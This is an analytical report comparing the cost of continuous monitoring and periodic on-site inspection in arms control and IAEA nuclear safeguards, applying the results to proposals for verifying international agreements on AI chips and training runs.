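| Running the portal, per year | 10–20 | 20–30 |
| Quota inspections, per year | 1–2 | 1–10 |

### The break-even duration at Votkinsk

The Congressional Budget Office did not calculate a break-even duration, but its figures make it possible to do so. Suppose inspectors could have visited Votkinsk at random times for the price of a quota inspection, that every visit during a violation found it (p = 1), and that the portal missed nothing. For a required detection probability of 90%, the earlier formula gives

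D* = 2.3 × c / M.

If only running costs are counted, a visit (c) cost $22,000 to $115,000 and a year of running the portal (M) cost $10 million to $20 million, so D* is between about 1 and 10 days. D* is this short because a visit cost only as much as running the portal for between ten hours and four days.

Construction adds to the portal's cost and so favors visits. Spread over 13 years at an assumed interest rate of 5%, the $45–50 million comes to about $5 million a year, which lowers D* to about 0.7–6.5 days. But the portal was not certain to last 13 years, because both countries would lose their portals if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one. If the portal had closed after three years, D* would have been about 0.5–3.6 days.

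If each visit had only a 50% chance of recognizing the violation, all these durations would double but still be short by the standards of missile production. Random visits would have been a cheaper way to catch a factory that assembled banned missiles for a month, if the treaty had allowed inspectors inside without limiting how often they came.

### Why the treaty had portals anyway

The money spent running the portal would have paid for between 87 and 909 visits a year, but the treaty set a quota of 20 for the entire Soviet Union and allowed none at the plant itself.

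The violation is also much shorter when seen from outside the plant, because inspectors at the gate can see only a missile leaving, which takes minutes. If it takes ten, random visits to the gate would need to average about 121,000 a year, or roughly one every four minutes, to have a 90% chance of catching it. Visits that frequent would nearly amount to a permanent presence and, at the lowest price per visit, would cost $2.7 billion a year.

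The same missile may then spend years at a base, where inspectors could find it at any time. The duration D therefore depends on where the inspectorate looks as well as on what the violator does. Soviet declarations listed 117 sites, so 20 visits a year to sites chosen at random would have had about a 16% chance of reaching any particular one within a year. All 185 visits over 13 years would have had a 79% chance. Both figures assume that the missile was at a declared site. Quota inspections could not have found a missile in a forest or an unlisted warehouse.

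Comparing the portal and the visits by price alone hides the fact that they checked different things. The portal checked one plant's output and would have missed a missile made earlier or elsewhere. The visits checked whether declared sites still contained what the Soviet Union said they did. Neither method could replace the other at any price, so the break-even duration applies only to a violation that both could observe.

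OTA recommended observing missiles at several stages of their lives, from production to destruction. A cheater would then have to build a separate, secret system for making, storing and repairing missiles, which satellites might detect. OTA thought that monitoring production or final assembly probably offered the best chance of detecting or deterring a hidden stockpile of mobile missiles. It also discussed tags, which inspectors could attach to permitted missiles as they left the factory. Inspectors who later visited a base could then identify an illegal missile by its missing or false tag. In the model's terms, tagging at the portal means that an event lasting minutes leaves evidence for as long as the missile exists.

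Inspections can also reduce the value of a violation to the violator. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* gives a framework that counts this effect as well as the higher chance of being caught. A missile that has to stay hidden, with a crew that can't train on it, is less useful than one at an ordinary base. The break-even calculation leaves this effect out for both methods.

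### The host's bill

Hosting the Soviet portal cost the United States more than running its own. Preparing the Magna site cost $105–110 million, of which about $100 million reportedly went to securing communications in the area so that the inspectors couldn't listen in. The 30 Soviet inspectors needed 50 to 60 US staff per rotation, including escorts whenever they left their quarters. Hosting cost $20–30 million a year. The inspectors' apartments, which had a swimming pool and tennis court, cost $1.6 million according to Harahan, and the Soviet Union paid for them.

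Because the treaty gave both sides the same rights, the United States couldn't have had Votkinsk without Magna, so it seems fairer to count both. Setting up the two portals cost $150–160 million and running them cost $30–50 million a year. With construction spread over 13 years as before, M is between $46 million and $67 million. The visits were reciprocal too. If the $1–10 million a year for hosting covered 20 Soviet visits, each cost $50,000 to $500,000, which raises the cost of a pair of visits to between $72,000 and $615,000. D* is then between about 0.9 and 11 days, close to the original result, because including hosting raises both costs by similar factors.

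The cost of disrupting production changes the result much more. The Congressional Budget Office estimated this cost at $0.1–5.0 million per factory inspection, including compensation to private owners for lost output. Its sources included a 1989 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, P-2159, in which Jeffrey Grotte, Stanley Horowitz and Julia Klare studied the cost of inspecting suspect sites under the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). If visits to Votkinsk had required equal access to a working American factory, adding the disruption cost would raise D* to between about 2 and 103 days. At the upper end, a portal that does not disrupt production is the cheaper way to detect any activity that lasts less than three months.

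Host costs also rise with the number of sites that might be inspected, even if few are. OTA put the direct cost of INF inspections to the US inspection agency at about $40 million a year. It estimated that preparing some tens of sites for possible START inspections might cost a few hundred million dollars, while preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions. An "anytime, anywhere" right of inspection may therefore be expensive for the host before anyone uses it. The model's price per visit omits this preparation cost, which the host pays for each listed site regardless of the number of visits.

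### Visits and sensors at missile silos

OTA found no way to determine the "right" number of inspections for a given level of confidence, except in limited cases such as sampling missiles in a designated area. Missile silos are one of those cases because they can't be moved, their number is known, and inspectors know what a violation looks like.

Edenburn and Trost (2000), in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, compared ways to monitor 154 Russian silos. Under a 1997 agreement, Russia would remove the warheads from the SS-18 missiles in these silos by the end of 2003 but could leave the missiles in place until the end of 2007. During those four years, Russia could have secretly put the warheads back. Edenburn and Trost assumed this would take 12 hours per missile and that crews could rearm eight missiles a day. They looked for the cheapest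 way to have a 90% chance of detecting the rearming before crews finished 30 missiles, which would take them less than four days.

If inspectors can detect rearming only while a crew is at work, they need frequent visits. Four of the 154 silos would be open at any moment, so inspecting one at random has a 2.6% chance of finding a crew. A 90% chance requires about 88 inspections in under four days, or about 8,500 a year, which Edenburn and Trost put at roughly 9,000. Inspectors who open the silo, or read a sensor that records whether its door has moved, can also detect a missile that crews have already rearmed. Their chance of success then grows with every rearmed missile, and about 2,000 inspections a year are enough.

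| Method | Checks a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors open silos and count warheads | 2,000 | $20 million |
| Inspectors read sensors on the doors | 2,000 | $4.5 million |
| Aircraft look for open doors | 9,000 | $3 million |
| Satellites look for open doors | 9,000 | $46 million |
| Door sensors report by satellite link | Continuous | $3.6 million |
| Unmanned aircraft patrol all the silos | Each silo about twice a day | $9.0 million |
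| Resident teams patrol all the silos | Each silo at least every 12 hours | $44.9 million |

As at Votkinsk, keeping a resident team on site costs far more than periodic visits. Replacing the team with sensors cuts the cost of continuous monitoring by more than nine-tenths, making it slightly cheaper than visits to read the same sensors. In this example, cost depends more on whether people or instruments do the monitoring than on whether checks are constant or occasional.

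The study also shows that each visit costs less when visits are frequent. A single trip to count the warheads in one silo, with seven inspectors and four escorts, cost $142,000. A full-time team of the same size could inspect 639 silos a year for $6.1 million, or about $9,500 each, because it would spend much less time on travel and preparation. A break-even calculation that uses the price of an occasional visit therefore overstates the cost of a program of frequent ones. The same applies to Votkinsk, where an inspectorate making hundreds of visits a year would probably not have flown a new team from Washington each time.

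Edenburn and Trost left false alarms, equipment failures and countermeasures out of their costs, and considered remote sensors the most uncertain option because of them. If every sensor gave one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to check 154 silos, which would cost $22 million in one-off trips. A full-time team would cost less, but would still bring the total for remote monitoring to nearly $10 million, more than twice the cost of sending inspectors to read the sensors at random.

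No treaty allowed anywhere near 2,000 visits. START allowed ten inspections a year to count warheads, which gave inspectors a little less than a 25% chance of discovering the operation before crews had rearmed all 154 missiles. The next inspection would have exposed it, but on average that would have come more than a month after the rearming was finished.

### Portals in later treaties

Negotiators of the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe rejected portals. According to the Congressional Budget Office, this was mainly because the burden would have been unequal. The treaty covered only the area between the Atlantic and the Urals, so factories in western Europe would have had foreign inspectors at their gates while those in North America and the eastern Soviet Union would not. European governments also feared for their technical secrets and didn't want a close watch on their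 arms exports. Similar objections defeated a plan for electronic sensors along transport routes.

The decision saved a lot of money. The office expected the treaty to cost the United States $25–100 million a year, even with 50 to 200 US inspections at Warsaw Pact bases and reconnaissance flights. It expected START to cost $100–390 million a year, including $80–210 million for portals. That estimate assumed four or five portals in each country.

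START, which the two countries signed in July 1991, kept portal monitoring for a narrower purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* describes the treaty's permanent monitoring of plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles, including any that might open later. Mobile missiles were the hardest to count after they left the factory because they are built to move around and avoid detection. Missiles in fixed silos are much easier to find, so there was less reason to pay for permanent monitoring of the plants that made them.

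New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had no portals. It allowed 18 visits a year, compared with 28 under START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Smith (2020) argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that the Obama administration gave up portals and other measures for minor cost savings, administrative convenience and freedom in deploying warheads. Smith is a critic of the treaty, and this is not an official account of the administration's motives.

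The savings are small relative to the whole defense budget but sizable relative to the cost of implementing the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012) includes an estimate that New START would cost the Defense Department $880.5–1,169 million over ten years, or about $88–117 million a year. A portal as expensive as the one at Votkinsk would have added $10–20 million a year in 1990 dollars, and more after inflation. For most combinations of these figures, that is at least a tenth of the annual total, excluding the cost of hosting a Russian portal in return.

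In exchange, the United States lost the ability to count mobile missiles as they left the factory. New START relied partly on serial numbers, which work much like OTA's tags. An inspector at a base can compare a missile's number with the declared list years after the missile left the plant. These checks suit violations that last as long as the missile does, but only if the violator keeps the missile at a base that inspectors are allowed to visit.

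## Records of running systems: nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has used both visits and instruments for decades and publishes yearly totals for each. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These records can be used to check the assumption, shared by every model so far, that an inspectorate with more instruments needs fewer visits.

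### How often inspectors come

The IAEA bases how often it inspects on timeliness goals, the times within which it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. For plutonium in spent reactor fuel, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms and the goal is three months. For natural uranium, it is ten tons and the goal is one year, because natural uranium takes much longer to turn into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is one month. IAEA (2025) describes a July 2025 letter in which the agency reminded Iran of this one-month goal.

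Diverted material stays missing, so the trace time is long and even infrequent visits will eventually find the loss if the inspectors measure well. The timeliness goals limit the detection delay, so they require frequent visits. If every visit recognizes a loss, visits every three months are certain to meet a three-month goal, even if the host knows the dates. Under Poisson timing, four visits a year have only a 63% chance of finding the loss within three months, and a 90% chance requires about nine visits a year. A one-month goal requires 12 visits a year on a fixed timetable, or about 28 under Poisson timing for a 90% chance. A fixed timetable is therefore much cheaper here if the host can't disguise the loss on the day of the visit, for example with borrowed material.

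The IAEA relaxes some goals in states that it trusts more. A state can sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information. If the IAEA then concludes that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can apply "integrated safeguards", a less intensive combination of measures. Under integrated safeguards, the goal for spent fuel at power plants can rise from three months to a year, which removes three of every four routine visits. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this rule change, which required no new cameras, saved several hundred days of inspection at light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

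### What the instruments record between visits

Refueling a light water reactor can take weeks. Cameras record the whole operation, so inspectors don't have to stay for it. Canadian-designed CANDU reactors are harder to monitor through visits because their operators replace fuel bundles several times a day. A typical CANDU reactor has about 20 sensors, which count the bundles as they leave the core and track them to the storage pond.

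Cameras record movement but not radiation, so the IAEA often analyzes pictures together with readings from neutron and gamma detectors. A picture can show why the radiation level changed. At research reactors, other instruments calculate the reactor's power from the temperature and flow of the cooling water. Unexpectedly high power could mean the operator is producing plutonium. At enrichment plants, a monitor on the pipes measures the enrichment of the uranium gas flowing through them. The agency first used this monitor at Natanz in Iran in January 2016 and expected it to reduce the number of samples inspectors had to take.

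Newer seals also save work because inspectors can check them on the spot, whereas the old metal caps had to go back to headquarters for examination. In some storage halls, a curtain of laser light detects anyone who enters, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask of spent fuel separately.

### The case that instruments save labor

In 1998, some instruments began sending readings to the headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. By the end of 2019, the agency was collecting 1,708 data streams from 140 facilities in 30 states, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). Cameras produced 775 of them, electronic seals 559, and radiation detectors and other sensors 374. By 2022, the agency was collecting more than 1,790 streams from 32 states.

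The agency estimated that remote transmission saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, a small part of its work. In 2019, its inspectors spent over 13,000 calendar days in the field, including travel and rest, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. If half of those days were person-days of inspection, a saving of 277 would be about 4% of them. The estimate covers only the benefit of sending the data, not the much larger benefit of having a camera at all.

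Installing, maintaining and supporting equipment in the field also takes labor. In 2019 it took 1,133 days of work, not counting travel and rest, up from about 1,004 the year before. That is four times as many days as remote transmission saved in 2010, although some of the time went on portable equipment that inspectors would need anyway. Even if all of it had gone on the agency's 1,425 cameras, each camera would have taken less than one day of work that year.

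### A regression on 43 years of data

If instruments replace visits, total inspection effort should fall as the number of data streams grows. A 2024 regression, a statistical method that estimates how a quantity varies with each of several others, tested this with the agency's annual figures from 1980 to 2022. It estimated the number of person-days of inspection from eight variables:

- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, in significant quantities
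- the number of nuclear facilities under safeguards
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants
- the number of states with an Additional Protocol
- the number of remote data streams
- the number of states under integrated safeguards
- spending from voluntary contributions, which pay for things such as equipment and training
- the year, to allow for steady growth over time

The first four measure the demand for inspection. The next three are innovations that should reduce it.

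Only integrated safeguards had the expected effect. Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year, while each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more. Voluntary spending made no detectable difference. Person-days also increased with the number of Additional Protocols and of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The finding on data streams was fragile, because they dropped out when the analysis removed the weakest variables one at a time, leaving only Additional Protocols, integrated safeguards and the year as clearly significant. A second set of regressions used the number of inspections as the outcome instead of person-days. With all eight variables included, none of the three innovations had a significant effect. With only the innovations and the year included, each additional state under integrated safeguards was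 associated with about ten fewer inspections, and data streams were again associated with slightly more, but this model explained little of the year-to-year variation.

The estimated reduction of 176 person-days per state is also doubtful. The agency applied integrated safeguards in 69 states in 2022, so the total reduction would be about 12,100 person-days, nearly as many as all the calendar days that inspectors spent in the field in 2019. An estimate from 2004 was far lower, at about 5% of all person-days and 20% of those at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. The estimated increase for each Additional Protocol was about as large as the reduction for integrated safeguards, which would add some 25,000 person-days across the roughly 140 protocols in force. Large opposite effects like these are a common sign that a regression can't separate two variables that rise together. Every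 state under integrated safeguards also has an Additional Protocol, and the numbers of both have grown since about 2000. Integrated safeguards probably do reduce inspection effort, because longer timeliness goals directly reduce the number of visits.

### Why more data streams went with more inspection

If each stream caused 2.5 additional person-days of inspection, the 1,790 streams of 2022 would have caused about 4,500. Nobody has suggested how a camera link could increase inspection work, so something else probably explains the association.

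One possible explanation is a shared trend. There were no data streams for the first 18 of the 43 years, and then their number grew quickly, while inspection effort rose unevenly for many other reasons. Including the year in the regression controls only for steady growth. The stream count is also inconsistent, because the agency counted facilities in some years and states or individual systems in others.

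Another is that the agency installs instruments where there is most to inspect. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which can process 800 tons of spent fuel a year, has more than 20 monitoring systems with hundreds of detectors. A plant like this also needs many inspectors. The regression counts reprocessing plants but doesn't account for their size. Comparing the same facilities before and after they got a remote link would be a much better test, but that can't be done with worldwide totals.

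Headquarters work can't explain the result, because person-days count only inspectors at a facility. When someone in Vienna reviews pictures that an inspector used to review on site, person-days should fall even if total labor doesn't. The regression therefore makes remote transmission look better than it is, and a fall in person-days wouldn't have proved a saving in labor. Software can reduce the review work itself. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency has authorized machine-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing pictures.

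The most convincing explanation is that the agency has a roughly fixed number of inspectors and uses them all. It had 276 at the end of 2018 and 269 at the end of 2019. If a remote link saves a day at one reactor, the inspector can spend that day at another plant, and total person-days stay the same. Person-days then mostly measure how many inspectors the agency can afford. The benefit of instruments would show up as more material and more facilities under safeguards for the same effort.

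### Costs per state and per facility

Cooley and colleagues looked for such a benefit in the agency's spending. They divided its regular safeguards budget by the number of states for which it drew conclusions each year, and found the result practically stable from 2010 to 2019. Instruments had improved constantly over those years, so they concluded that the improvements didn't seem to have significantly affected efficiency.

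Their figures don't really support this conclusion. They compared each year with the one before and rounded the ratio to one decimal place, so growth of 2% or 3% a year appears as 1.0 every time. Over the whole period, the cost per state rose by 24%. Their data also allow other comparisons, calculated here without adjusting for inflation:

| Measure | 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular safeguards budget | €110.2 million | €142.9 million | +30% |
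| Budget per state | €630,000 | €781,000 | +24% |
| Budget per facility or group of smaller locations | €94,000 | €108,000 | +15% |
| Budget per significant quantity of material | €640 | €660 | +3% |

Prices in the euro area rose by somewhat more than 10% in those years, so after inflation the agency spent more per state, about the same per facility and rather less per significant quantity. None of these measures isolates instruments, and the number of states is a particularly poor measure because costs differ so much between states. In 2019 the agency's estimated costs ranged from €26,000 for many states with little or no nuclear activity to about €20 million for Japan. Japan, Iran and Canada accounted for 40% of the costs that the agency could assign to individual states. Cooley and colleagues called the measure possibly too crude, and thought that efficiency had probably improved, given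 the growth in material and facilities.

Cooley and colleagues were more confident about other changes. The agency has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, close to many of the facilities it visits most. They reported that basing inspectors there doubled the number of inspection days each could carry out, reduced travel costs and equipment shipments, and made the equipment more reliable. One operator also coordinated work at three facilities so that a single team could inspect them all. Cooley and colleagues gave no data for the doubling and noted that nobody had systematically documented such savings, so these are the judgments of experienced insiders, not measurements.

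If the doubling is right, it changes the break-even duration considerably. At the hypothetical site from the earlier sections, a $100,000 visit gave a break-even duration of 35 days. If labor accounts for three-quarters of that cost, halving the labor cost reduces the cost of a visit to $62,500 and the break-even duration to 22 days. An inspectorate comparing instruments with visits should therefore first ask whether it could station its inspectors closer to the sites.

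### What a day in the field costs

The break-even formula requires a price per visit, and the agency's 2019 accounts support several very different prices. The agency spent €163 million on safeguards that year, including voluntary contributions. Of this, 71% went to staff, 8% to contracts, 6% to equipment, 5% to travel and 10% to other costs.

Averaged over the 13,000 days in the field, all travel spending comes to about €600 a day and the whole budget to about €12,500. The agency's work on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost about €3,400 per day in the field in 2019. That work took 1,196 calendar days in the field and cost €4.1 million, including the associated work at headquarters.

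The cost of a visit depends on the decision being made. An agency considering one more trip with its existing staff might pay little more than the travel. For an agency expanding its program of visits, the Iran figure is a better guide, because more visits need more inspectors and analysts. Setting up a similar inspectorate from nothing, as some have proposed for AI, would also mean paying for laboratories, training and management. But instruments would require most of that spending too, so charging it all to visits would make instruments seem much better than they are.

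Inspectors also spend most of their time away from the field. The agency had about 245 inspector-years available in 2019, and inspectors averaged just over 50 calendar days in the field for each one. Much of the rest presumably goes on planning, reports and evaluation. A remote link that saves an inspector one day at a reactor doesn't necessarily reduce this other work.

At the Iran price, the 277 person-days that remote transmission saved in 2010 would be worth about €0.9 million a year, or €1.9 million if each also saved a day of travel or rest. That is about 1% of the agency's spending in 2019. The saving may still exceed the cost of the transmission link, because the cameras and detectors were already installed.

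### Measuring everything or sampling

At plants that handle nuclear material in bulk form, such as gas, powder or liquid, inspectors compare what went in, what came out and what is still there. Traditionally, they rely on the operator's measurements and check a sample of them. Alternatively, the inspectorate can install its own instruments to measure all the declared material as it flows through the plant.

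In *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, Jarman and Smith (2016) compared inspection and unattended monitoring statistically. They calculated how the probability of detection grows over time for sampling and for unattended monitoring in simple scenarios of material loss, and showed that the two probabilities are fairly easy to combine. They wanted to help inspectorates divide a limited budget between the two methods while still detecting losses in time.

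An invented example shows why the comparison depends on time. Suppose a plant fills cylinders with uranium and the operator removes some material from one cylinder a month. An unattended scale and radiation detector check every cylinder but have only a 20% chance of recognizing the loss. Inspectors visit every month and make precise measurements on a random 10% of the cylinders, with a 95% chance of recognizing a loss in any cylinder they measure. If all the checks are independent, the chance of having detected the diversion is:

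| Cylinders affected | Unattended monitoring | Monthly sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 49% | 26% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% | 96% |

The imprecise instruments do better because they check ten times as many cylinders. But if the operator takes so little from each cylinder that the instruments detect only 2% of the losses, their chance of detection after ten cylinders is only 18%. Sampling still has a 63% chance, assuming the inspectors' measurements work as well as before. The 89% figure is also too high if the instruments' errors are systematic, because repeated checks then add little.

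Unattended measurement seems most useful at large enrichment plants. These plants make low-enriched uranium for power stations, but an operator could misuse one to make highly enriched uranium. In *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) simulated this misuse, both during the changeover and once the plant was running steadily, and found that it is difficult to detect in time at modern large plants. Unattended instruments with remote monitoring could speed up detection and let the agency follow up quickly.

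Inspectors at these plants now weigh and measure only some of the cylinders. PNNL, a US government laboratory, proposed using radiation detectors to trigger cameras whenever a cylinder passes, so that cylinder movements would be checked continuously. It expected substantial cost savings because the agency could reduce its frequent visits. This is a forecast for one type of plant. It is more plausible than a general claim that instruments save labor, because the instruments would do a specific job that now brings inspectors to the plant.

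### How often the equipment fails

In 2019, the IAEA's surveillance systems, radiation measurement systems, other unattended monitors and electronic seals all exceeded a target of 99% availability. For the year to June 2025, the agency reported availability of more than 99.9%. It attributes this to backup components, modular designs and preventive maintenance.

However, the IAEA's definition of availability differs from the one in the models. The IAEA divides the number of system failures by the number of times it used the systems, then subtracts the result from one. A single failure in 1,000 uses gives 99.9% whether the system was down for an hour or three months. The figure therefore can't serve as A, the share of time that the equipment works, in the outage formula, and it isn't comparable with the 98% requirement for stations that monitor for nuclear explosions.

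The length of an outage depends on how the inspectorate learns of it. Suppose a camera fails on average once in ten years and inspectors discover the failure only at their next visit. With visits every three months, the average outage lasts six weeks and the camera works about 98.8% of the time. With one visit a year, the average outage lasts six months and the camera works 95% of the time. If a remote link reports the failure and a technician repairs the camera within a week, it works 99.8% of the time. Remote links are therefore more valuable when visits are less frequent, as they are under integrated safeguards.

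A second camera covers some of the remaining gap. PNNL recommended at least two cameras at each point where cylinders pass, because one may fail, get knocked out of position or have its view blocked. A blocked or displaced camera may go on taking pictures, so a count of system failures could miss the problem.

### The cost of replacing equipment

Equipment costs tend to be concentrated in certain years. In June 2025 the agency's register of safeguards equipment listed about 55,600 items, which had cost more than €259 million. The register includes computers and laboratory equipment as well as cameras, detectors and seals. In 2019 the agency spent about €10 million on equipment, or 6% of spending. At that rate, replacing everything at its original price would take about 26 years, far longer than most electronics last. If the equipment lasted ten years on average, the agency would need about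 €26 million a year to replace it, before interest and inflation.

The agency expects equipment replacements from the late 2020s onward to cost more than it has received for replacements in the past. An inspectorate that looked only at recent equipment spending would therefore underestimate M, a mistake the annuity method avoids.

Instruments also carry more financial risk because the IAEA often relies on voluntary contributions for expensive equipment, although it pays for verification mainly from its regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. In 2019 the United States provided 68% of the voluntary money that the agency allotted to safeguards, so a decision by one government could delay the replacement of instruments in many countries.

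### When travel becomes difficult

The cost of visits can rise sharply too. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field and another 2,135 in quarantine, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*. Quarantine therefore added about 15% to the time needed for field work. Some inspectors also had to drive across Europe, and the IAEA chartered aircraft to reach some sites.

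If the cost of a visit to the hypothetical site had risen by the same 15%, the break-even duration would have increased from 35 days to 40. But 15% is an average over all trips, and a single visit could cost much more. An inspector who had to quarantine for two weeks before five days of work and travel would need 19 days instead of five. If the cost of the visit rose in proportion, the break-even duration would be 133 days, and continuous monitoring would be cheaper for catching violations that last up to four months. Days in the field stayed high after the pandemic, at over 14,000 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the agency hadn't permanently switched from visits to instruments.

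Instruments already in place kept working while travel was difficult, and remote data helped the agency track material that inspectors couldn't easily reach. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has also restricted inspectors' access to some facilities, where the agency says its cameras, unattended monitors and remote links have played a vital role. Three Ukrainian nuclear power plants have resumed sending spent fuel to a central store at Chornobyl, where safeguards rely on unattended monitoring and remote transmission.

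An average price per visit leaves out this benefit, but an inspectorate can include it by estimating how often travel might become impossible and for how long. If inspectors couldn't reach a site for three months once every ten years, visits would be unavailable 2.5% of the time, about the same as an instrument with 97.5% availability. As with instruments, the average understates the danger, because the host would know exactly when nobody could come. Instruments can't run indefinitely without people either. For example, the battery-powered neutron detectors that the IAEA attaches to casks of spent fuel in transit can work for up to eight weeks before someone has to service them.

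## Proposals and expert estimates for data centers

No international agreement yet limits what data centers may compute, so there are no accounts to study like those for missiles and nuclear material. Researchers have published proposals for how inspectors could check such an agreement, with rough estimates of how soon each method would be ready. Most of these proposals would regulate AI through its chips, since the most capable models need thousands of specialized ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that chips make a good target because inspectors can detect and count them and governments can restrict who gets them, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

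### What inspectors would check

An agreement might require that declared chips be present and unaltered, that nobody use them for a forbidden training run, and that the site stay within declared limits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries register their chips and that inspectors count them and confirm the identity of a random sample. As with diverted nuclear material, even infrequent visits will eventually find a missing chip, unless the host replaces it with a convincing fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed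 as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The per-visit detection probability, p, is therefore much higher if inspectors switch the machines on than if they only read the labels.

A forbidden training run is harder to see. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while inference means running a finished model to answer questions. The same chips can do both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. An inspector who walks past the racks during a forbidden run sees the same chips and cables as on any other day, and the building looks no different after the run ends. Without access to code or records,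 both p and the trace time are close to zero.

Inspectors could physically check limits on how chips are connected. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, but a group of chips doing inference exchanges little more than text with the outside. Scher and Thiergart estimated both flows for a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes a second that inference needs. They assumed that better methods could cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, and suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. Even with those methods, the limit would make training across groups take about 100 times as long.

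At that speed, loading the model onto the chips would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An inspector can confirm during a visit that the switch is in the right position, but the host can move it afterward and move it back before the next visit. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine visits with cameras.

### Starting with people

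The main argument for visits is that they need no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras "almost immediately." (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.) Greater access can also make up for missing technology. An inspector who can read the code on a chip has less need for a sensor that infers the chip's activity from the power supply.

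The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips, so they would be closer to resident inspectors than to visiting ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later allow fewer inspections. If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the host would have to switch them off, and the inspectorate would check continuously that they stayed off. The disruption cost would then be the value of everything those chips could have produced.

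*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including this one. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include monitoring devices on or beside the chips. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, so the number of proposals with inspectors isn't evidence that inspectors are cheap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the permitted amount of computing falls, because more organizations will have enough chips to break the rules. They also expect hidden sites to become the weakest point. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Neither visits nor instruments at declared sites would find those, just as quota inspections couldn't find missiles hidden elsewhere.

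Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective for confirming where exported chips are, but too labor-intensive and costly for routine use. They suggest a cheap continuous check instead, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places. Inspectors would travel only for high-risk exports or when something looked wrong. The continuous check can't show what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart worry that a host could move chips and use them between routine visits, in which case they suggest cameras and a guarded perimeter.

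### Instruments as the main layer

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, would make continuous monitoring the main layer from the start, with on-site visits as a backup. They base this on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, in which inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. For AI, the three authors propose a global network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally.

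The treaty record is weak evidence for this design because it shows what negotiators agreed to, but not what the methods cost or how well they worked. The evidence may also come from the wrong part of the record. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which presents the underlying data, reports that the parties inspected each other directly under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. An agreement built around the United States and China, like MIRI's draft, would resemble these mechanisms in many ways, and remote monitoring has been much rarer among them.

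A better argument for instruments is that they can record computations that a visitor can't see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually verify compliance without the others. The six don't include routine visits. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

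Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months. Visits would normally be a good way to catch violations that last this long, but instruments are still attractive because p, the chance that a visit detects a violation under way, is so low. Ten visits during a training run achieve little if none of the inspectors can recognize the run.

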